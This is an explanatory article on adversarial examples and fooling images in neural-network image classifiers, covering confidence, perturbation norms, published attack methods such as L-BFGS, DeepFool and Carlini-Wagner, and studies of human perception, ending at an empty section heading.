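# Adversarial perturbations and fooling images in image classification, and whether generative classifiers resist them

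## Image classifiers, confidence and the distance between images

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern ones are neural networks. Engineers train a network on a large collection of pictures labelled by people, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match theirs. A good network makes few mistakes on new pictures of the same sort, but it can make bad ones when someone designs the input to cause them. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, date this discovery to 2013 and count thousands of papers on it since. Following the argument takes a little mathematics, mostly about treating a picture as a list of numbers.

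### Pictures as lists of numbers

A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values. Written out row by row, these values form a list, called a vector, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour picture needs three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. One step of brightness is then about 0.004.

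Three datasets come up often. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, half written by US Census Bureau employees and half by high-school students. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture consists of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels. According to *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky), the data file stores each one as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue, for a total of 3,072.

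ImageNet is far bigger. The version most researchers use has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and that paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the object. When the team checked 1,500 test labels by hand, five were wrong. The photographs vary in size, so users shrink and crop them, commonly to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers per picture. Running experiments on the full dataset takes a lot of computation. Most attack papers use only part of ImageNet, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples*, and much of the early evidence comes from MNIST, whose results may not carry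 over to photographs.

### From pixels to probabilities

Convolutional networks were the standard tool for image classification from 2012 onwards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now usually called AlexNet, which made the method famous. AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input.

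AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each a small block of weights measuring 11 by 11 pixels by 3 colours. The network lays a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the results, which gives one number for how well that patch matches the filter. Then it moves the filter along by four pixels and repeats. The weights stay the same at every position, so the network needs far fewer than if each position had its own. After training, many of the filters respond to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour. Next, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and in the last three layers each unit takes input from every output of the layer before. The final layer outputs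 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a three-class network gives logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 158.5, gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The label is "cat", and the confidence, which is the probability assigned to the chosen label, is 93.6%. Subtracting 100 from all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling all three raises the confidence to 99.7%.

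Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. For the picture above, the loss is 0.07 if the correct label is cat and 4.07 if it is frog. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little further by widening the gaps between logits. This probably explains some of the extreme confidence of trained networks. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping competitors from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 network.

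### Why high confidence is not familiarity

A confidence of 99% does not show that the training data contained many similar pictures. Softmax divides a total of one among the known classes, and a CIFAR-10 network has no eleventh class for "none of these", so its ten probabilities add up to one even when the image shows a teapot. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects about a decade of researchers' warnings against reading softmax output as a measure of a model's knowledge.

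In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained ordinary networks on one dataset and recorded their average confidence on others and on blurred random noise. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison that included unblurred noise. In the table, the unrelated pictures are photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks and pictures of clothing for the MNIST networks. With ten classes, a network that spread its probability evenly would have 10% confidence.

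| Trained on | Source | Own test pictures | Unrelated pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hein and colleagues | 94.9% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tang and colleagues | 98.0% | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| MNIST | Hein and colleagues | 99.1% | 65.4% | 46.3% |
| MNIST | Tang and colleagues | 99.5% | 58.8% | 27.2% |

The CIFAR-10 networks are clearly overconfident on noise. The MNIST networks are much less so, but this doesn't hold for every MNIST network and every kind of noise. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed another kind of random noise to a small MNIST network without convolutions, and its average confidence was 91%.

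Hein and colleagues also proved that, for a network built from ReLUs and the other usual parts, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes the confidence approach 100%. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Because the regions are finite in number and convex (each contains the straight line between any two of its points), the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a steady rate, and the gaps between logits, which determine the confidence, grow without limit. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

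The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit, so it does not strictly apply to real images, whose pixel values cannot exceed 1. To test whether this limit matters, the team scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for MNIST. When they forced the pixel values back into the allowed range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, and the MNIST network on 98.7%. The limit on pixel values therefore offers little protection against overconfidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially constructed extra class removes this overconfidence.

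Confidence is still useful for comparing inputs, though a single value is not very informative on its own. In the experiment where the network's average confidence on noise was 91%, Hendrycks and Gimpel also compared the noise with real digits that the network had labelled correctly. For a randomly chosen pair of one digit and one noise image, the network is more confident about the digit roughly 90% of the time.

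### The gradient with respect to the input

During training, a computer calculates the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The list of these rates is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the computer uses it to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation also works with the weights fixed and the pixels free to move. The result is the input gradient, a list as long as the picture itself, with one rate for each pixel value. Suppose the first three entries are 0.5, −2 and 0.1. Raising the first pixel value by 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the loss. Lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.02, because the minus sign means that the loss rises as the pixel gets darker. The third hardly matters. For a small change η (eta) to the picture x, the effects simply add up:

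loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_nη_n

where g₁ to g_n are the entries of the gradient. Among all small changes of the same overall length, the one proportional to the gradient raises the loss fastest. The approximation gets worse as the change grows, so an attacker may have to recompute the gradient after each small step. Computing it directly requires the network's weights. An attack that uses them is a white-box attack, and most white-box attacks, according to Akhtar and colleagues, rely on gradients.

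### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image with a norm. The two most common in this field are the max norm and the L2 norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

If an image with four pixel values, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40), is changed to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90, 0.40), the change is (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). Its max norm is 0.04, and its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

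The max norm and the L2 norm can rank the same two changes differently. Shifting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.03, about eight steps of brightness out of 255, gives a max norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both norms. The second change is therefore much larger than the first under the max norm but smaller under the L2 norm. A claim that a classifier withstands changes "up to 0.03" is meaningless unless the norm is given. Researchers call the maximum permitted size of a change the perturbation budget and write it as ε (epsilon).

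Neither norm measures resemblance as people judge it. A small enough distance guarantees that two pictures look alike, but pictures that look alike can also be far apart. Distance works tolerably well on MNIST, where the digits are centred and all the same size. LeCun and colleagues list error rates between 3% and 5% for programs that give each test digit the label of its nearest training digits by L2 distance, against just under 1% for an early convolutional network. Distance is a worse guide to resemblance between photographs. An experiment in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* retrieved the training photographs that AlexNet's last hidden layer placed closest to a given test photograph. The matches for an elephant were elephants in many different poses, and they were generally not close to the test photograph when compared pixel by pixel.

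### Discriminative and generative classifiers

AlexNet models one thing, the probability of each label given the picture, written p(y|x). That makes it a discriminative classifier. A generative classifier goes the other way round. It models how likely a picture is within each class, p(x|y), and then gets to the label by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the class is overall. The denominator p(x), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the image regardless of its class, which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes.

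Suppose two clerks sort letters into Spanish and Portuguese. The discriminative clerk has learned telltale signs, such as "ñ" for Spanish and "ã" for Portuguese. The generative clerk knows both languages well enough to judge how often a given phrase would appear in each. If 80% of the letters are Spanish, and a phrase appears in one in a million Spanish letters and six in a million Portuguese ones, multiplying by how common each language is gives 0.8 and 1.2 per million. These add up to 2 per million, which is p(x), and the probability of Portuguese is 1.2 / 2 = 60%. If the phrase were a thousand times rarer in both languages, the probability would still be 60%, but p(x) would be a thousand times smaller. The generative clerk computes p(x) to do the division, while the discriminative clerk never computes it.

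Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) note in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that a generative classifier can end in a softmax, just as a discriminative one can. Its logits are then the logarithms of p(x|y) p(y), the joint probability of the picture x and the label y. The hard part is modelling p(x|y) for pictures. Naive Bayes, the best-known generative classifier, treats every pixel as independent of the others once the class is known, which is plainly false of photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to match. Better generative classifiers use neural networks to model p(x|y).

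### Two ways to fail

Classifiers fail on designed inputs in two opposite ways, which Yuan and colleagues class as false negatives and false positives. An adversarial example is a picture that a person can still recognise easily, but with a tiny alteration, the adversarial perturbation, that changes the classifier's label. For example, AlexNet labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "ostrich". A fooling image is unrecognisable to a person, but the classifier assigns it to a known class with high confidence.

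## Small changes that flip a classifier's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a deep network that labels a photograph correctly will often give a different label after someone alters every pixel by a brightness step or two. They named these altered images adversarial examples and defined the search for them as a mathematical problem that researchers still use as a starting point.

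### The shortest change that works

Write f for a classifier that takes a list x of m pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and returns a label. Pick a wrong label l. The adversarial perturbation r is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change. The first condition requires the classifier to assign the label l to x + r. The second keeps every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image. If several changes tie for shortest, any of them can be used. This is a targeted attack because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts, so the shortest change is never longer than in a targeted attack.

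For a very simple classifier, we can calculate exactly the smallest change that flips its answer. Suppose pictures have only two pixels, a and b, and the classifier computes the score 3a + 4b − 3.3, answering "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it isn't. The picture (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.5, so the classifier answers "cat". The boundary between the two labels is a straight line, and the shortest path to it is at right angles to the line, in the direction opposite to the weights (3, 4). The distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08), and the new picture, (0.54, 0.42), scores exactly zero, so the classifier answers "dog".

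A deep network's boundaries bend, so no such formula exists for it. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the answer. They began by replacing the strict requirement f(x + r) = l with a penalty, and minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term increases with the size of the change, the second increases as the probability of the wrong label l decreases, and the number c sets their relative weight.

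For a given c, they searched for the best r with the optimisation method L-BFGS. Like ordinary gradient descent, it moves the pixel values in a direction that lowers the total. It also uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the surface curves, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. They used the box-constrained version, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Then they repeated the search with different values of c. If c is tiny, size costs almost nothing, and the search returns a large change that the network labels l with great confidence. If c is very large, the picture hardly moves and keeps its old label. The shortest change comes from the largest c at which the label still flips. (The paper asks for the smallest such c, which looks like a slip, since c multiplies the length.)

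This procedure would find the shortest adversarial perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A network's loss isn't convex, so the search can settle in a dip that is not the lowest. The length it finds is therefore only an upper limit on the minimum, and later methods did find shorter perturbations.

### The first results

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example with barely visible changes for every image they tried, on every network. Their best-known pictures show a handful of ordinary photographs, each next to an altered copy that AlexNet labels "ostrich". The team chose the photographs at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065.

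Distortion here means the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. Unlike the L2 norm, it doesn't grow with the number of pixels. A distortion of 0.0065 is between one and two brightness steps out of 255, and the team had to magnify the differences tenfold to print them. They also altered images so that a car detector stopped recognising the cars in them. The detector was built on a network trained on about ten million unlabelled YouTube images.

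The more detailed measurements come from MNIST and six small models, none of them convolutional. For each model, the team measured the average distortion needed to reduce its accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Three of the models are linear, with no hidden layers, and differ in how strongly training penalised large weights. The last uses features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The final column gives the distortion as an L2 norm, calculated by multiplying it by 28, the square root of 784.

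| Model | Error on test digits | Average distortion | As an L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Among these models, accuracy on ordinary digits poorly predicts resistance to adversarial perturbations. The two most accurate models are among the three easiest to fool, while the hardest to fool gets a fifth of the test digits wrong. Depth can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because the linear models have them too.

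### Why random noise is a different test

Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to the digits, drawing each pixel's change from a normal distribution (bell curve). When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, people can hardly read the digits, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

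Milder noise gives a fairer comparison because the digits stay readable. For the network with two layers of 200 units, noise of 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%, while adversarial changes averaging 0.065 caused an error rate of 100%.

The two-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. The change (−0.06, −0.08) changed the answer from cat to dog. The change (0.08, −0.06) is equally long but runs parallel to the boundary, so the score stays at 0.5. Random noise has a random direction, and in a picture with hundreds of pixels, most of it goes into directions that barely affect the answer. An adversarial perturbation is entirely in a direction that affects the answer. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still get every attacked image wrong, because noise tests a typical change of a given size while an attack looks for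 the worst one.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but densely packed, like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a number drawn at random is almost never rational. This would explain how a network can do well on thousands of test pictures when nearly every one of them has an adversarial example close to it. They did not measure how common such examples are.

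### How far a network can stretch a small change

A tiny change in the pixels can flip a label only if it becomes a large change in the logits. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit on this amplification for each layer. A layer has a Lipschitz constant of L if two inputs a distance d apart always produce outputs no more than L × d apart. For a layer of weights followed by a ReLU, the constant is at most the largest factor by which the weights can lengthen a vector. The ReLU can't increase this factor, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two points further apart, and max pooling can't increase it either.

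The limits for AlexNet's eight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The limit for several layers in a row is the product of their separate limits, which is about 793,000 here if AlexNet's normalisation steps are ignored. With that limit, a change to the picture with an L2 norm of 0.01 could move the logits by nearly 8,000, while a logit lead of 3 is enough to make a network fairly confident.

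That doesn't prove that any such change exists. Each layer reaches its limit only for inputs that differ in one particular direction, and the layer before it may never produce a difference in that direction. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged. The ReLUs make the product an even looser bound because they discard part of the signal.

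A small bound, however, can prove that small changes won't flip the label. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a change r can alter the gap between two logits by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖₂. If the correct logit leads all the others by g, no change shorter than g / (√2 × L) can flip the label. For a lead of 3 and AlexNet's bound of 793,000, this guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.0000027. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step is more than a thousand times longer, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training. They also said that the bounds don't explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

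### Better searches

The L-BFGS search is slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is faster because it treats the network as linear at each step. It uses the gradients of the logits to estimate the distance from the current picture to the boundary with every other class, then moves the picture to the nearest boundary using the same arithmetic as for the two-pixel classifier. Because the real boundary is curved, this step usually misses, so the method recalculates and moves the picture again until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the whole change by 2% to make sure the picture has crossed the boundary.

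DeepFool is an untargeted attack that is not guaranteed to find the shortest change. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the vector length of its changes averaged 3.0% of the picture's, compared with 3.9% for L-BFGS. It took 0.22 seconds per picture, while L-BFGS took more than 7. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool needed changes of only 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack.

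Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to a penalty with an adjustable weight c but replaced the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has flipped, so minimising it pushes the search further than necessary. The loss in their best attack is the gap between the highest of the other logits and the target's logit, set to zero once the target's logit is the highest. Of the seven loss formulas they compared, the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst.

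They also removed the need for a box constraint by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This always lies between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust w freely. Finally, because image files store only whole brightness steps, they rounded the results and repaired any that no longer worked. Most earlier work had skipped this.

Their attack never failed, and its changes were much smaller than DeepFool's. For the easiest wrong label, the average L2 norm was 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. A version for the max norm changed ImageNet labels with an average max norm of 0.004, which is one brightness step. Forcing the network to give the least likely of the labels they tried took about 0.01. The attacks ran ten to a hundred times slower than most earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per picture.

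### Whether people can see the change

Much of the later work fixes a perturbation budget instead of looking for the shortest change. Whether anyone can see a change within the budget depends on the budget's size and the picture, though papers often call such changes imperceptible.

The field's most familiar example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, is a photograph that a network labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change with a budget of 0.007, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Nobody can see the difference. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file couldn't even store it. (On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two steps. The two statements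 agree if the network's pixel values ran from −1 to 1.)

A budget of 0.25 on MNIST lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white. This turns patches of the black background visibly grey, although the digit usually stays readable. The standard budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255 or about 0.031, is between this and the smaller budget above.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how well people spot such changes. They showed 330 online participants photographs of birds, 224 by 224 pixels, and asked whether each had been altered. Participants spotted more than 80% of the altered photographs at a max-norm budget of 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so people glancing at a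 picture would probably notice less. The photographs are also much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the percentages may not apply to that dataset.

Undefended networks fail at perturbations well below the size that people notice. On the same kind of bird photographs, one ordinary network fell from 74% accuracy to 0.15% at a budget of 1/255. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92% to 39% at 1/255 and to 0.04% at 4/255. An attacker needs far less than 8/255 against such networks, and that budget is a demanding test only for networks trained to resist attack.

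Norms became the standard measure largely by habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 heavily cited ones used norms on pixels. Half of those did so because earlier papers had, and none of the rest gave evidence that norms match human perception. Its experiments with human viewers led to a warning against defining a small change by pixel norms or by several proposed replacements, including distances computed from a neural network's internal features. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected people's ratings of adversarial images and also concluded that norms don't track human judgment. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation is hard for people to see but has a large norm.

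### Whether the changes fool people too

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations large enough to notice could also mislead people who had very little time to look. They added a stage to each of ten networks that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

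Any visible change might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. To control for this, some trials flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but removes almost all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In another part of the experiment, neither of the labels offered was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered to make a network classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the attacker's target label more often than chance.

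The effect was modest. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the drop in accuracy at about 10%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and estimates that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. People with unlimited viewing time generally named the pictures correctly.

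Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the maximum perturbation to between 2 and 16 brightness steps. They showed people two altered copies of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In the most convincing version, the picture showed neither of the two classes being tested. One copy of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The experimenters sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck, so people could not get both answers right simply by preferring the cleaner copy.

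About 390 people took part in each version, and their choices leaned the same way as the networks' labels. When the attack could change pixels by at most 2 brightness steps, people picked the copy it predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. People's bias grew when larger changes were allowed, but they still made few mistakes when naming a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. So people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, but far more weakly, and it took hundreds of participants and a forced choice to detect the effect.

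Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much stronger effect when they changed the kind of network used to design the perturbation. They allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30 on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of that size does not stop people recognising the object. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers, but those designed with a network trained on adversarial examples made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. When the experimenters aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

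An L2 norm of 30 spread over 150,528 values averages about 20 brightness steps, roughly twelve times the distortion in the ostrich pictures. This is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, but it is visible. It is also unclear whether these viewers made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants wrong because people with more time gave the original label. But if most viewers see a frog in an altered picture of a dog, it may have become a picture of a frog.

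### Small changes that alter the right answer

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the original label stays correct after any change within the budget, so any other answer counts as an error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption fails at budgets commonly used on MNIST. They looked for changes that make people see a different digit but leave the classifier's answer the same, which makes that answer wrong.

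Their program took a digit and searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. With a max-norm budget of 0.4, white strokes can fade to 0.6 and black background can rise to 0.4, which comes close to erasing one stroke and drawing another. A team member also edited digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

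| Max-norm budget | Changes made by the program | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team tested these digits on a classifier with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its label. The proof is correct, and the classifier kept its original label on 96% of the program's 100 digits, but it agreed with people on only about 60% of them. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from guessing at random.

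Other classifiers built to resist attack had the same problem. On the program's successful changes at a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Analysis by synthesis, a generative classifier for digits known for its robustness, agreed 18% of the time, and a variant for black-and-white digits agreed 8% of the time. Strong results under a large budget can therefore mean that a classifier's answer stays the same when it should change, and this applies equally to generative and discriminative classifiers.

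Choosing a better budget doesn't solve the problem. Every picture has a smallest change that would make people label it differently. A classifier that keeps its answer beyond that size will be wrong about the changed picture, but one that keeps its answer only up to that size can still be fooled by larger changes that people find harmless, such as a slight rotation. Avoiding both errors completely requires a measure of distance that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had one could label every new picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

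Photographs have the same problem, most obviously when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry. The L2 norms of these changes were 19 and 22, both below the limit of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used. Random noise with the same norms was invisible. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a 2018 finding by Co and colleagues that a max-norm change of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

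An attack can change what a picture shows, so that its original label is wrong. For years this hardly affected results on photographs, because networks failed under perturbations far too small to do that. It now matters on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that set a record for accuracy under attack, and reports that people also mislabeled many of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Standard scoring counts all of those pictures as the network's errors, including the ones that no longer match their labels.

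## Unrecognisable images given confident labels

A fooling image is unrecognisable to people, but a classifier labels it confidently. Unlike an adversarial example, which starts as a real picture with a correct label, a fooling image can start as random noise or a blank canvas and be changed without limit. None of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call these inputs rubbish class examples. They say a good classifier that scores each class separately should give every class a probability near zero, while one that ends in a softmax should give all classes almost equal probabilities.

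### Three ways to make a fooling image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used three methods to make fooling images for two convolutional networks: a version of AlexNet, and LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits.

The first evolves raw pixels. The program keeps the best image found so far for each class, starting from random noise. At each step it picks one of these images, changes some of its pixel values at random and runs the result through the network. If the altered copy gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image. Each pixel value initially has a 10% chance of changing, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The search needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights.

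The second method uses the same archive but evolves a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes it repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture, and the results look like regular patterns instead of static. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such networks to breed pictures of recognisable objects by choosing the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that their search would produce recognisable pictures too.

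The third method, gradient ascent, does need the weights. It starts from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient of the chosen class's probability until the confidence reaches 99.99%. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step makes the images more recognisable and lowers the confidence a little.

### What the searches found

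On MNIST, every run that evolved raw pixels found, within 50 generations, images that LeNet assigned to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. These images look like static. Patterned images reached that confidence after only a few generations. Those labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

Raw-pixel images did much worse on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, their median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. That is close to AlexNet's median confidence of 86.7% on the real validation photographs it labelled correctly, and well above its median of 60.3% on all of them, according to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

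The low figure for raw pixels reflects a short search. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet with the original 8,000 or so tries per class and got a median confidence of 25.89%. With 50,000 tries per class, the median was 99.91%. So fooling a network requires neither regular patterns nor a small training set, though regular patterns take fewer tries.

Many of the patterned images contain something typical of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only had to find features that distinguish a class from the others, and those features did not have to form an object. It often repeated one feature many times. To test whether this repetition mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the classifier's confidence fell slightly, so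 the extra copies had been raising it.

They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects, because a network that had learned global shape should be less confident about a picture with many rows of buttons. The drops in confidence were small and the test covered only selected images, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, although modern training methods and architectures reduced this reliance considerably.

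Fooling images were hardest to produce for the dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has many breeds, so the network may have learned them more thoroughly. The softmax may also contribute, because an image that scores well for one spaniel breed tends to score well for others, and they split the probability.

### Noise that needs almost no search

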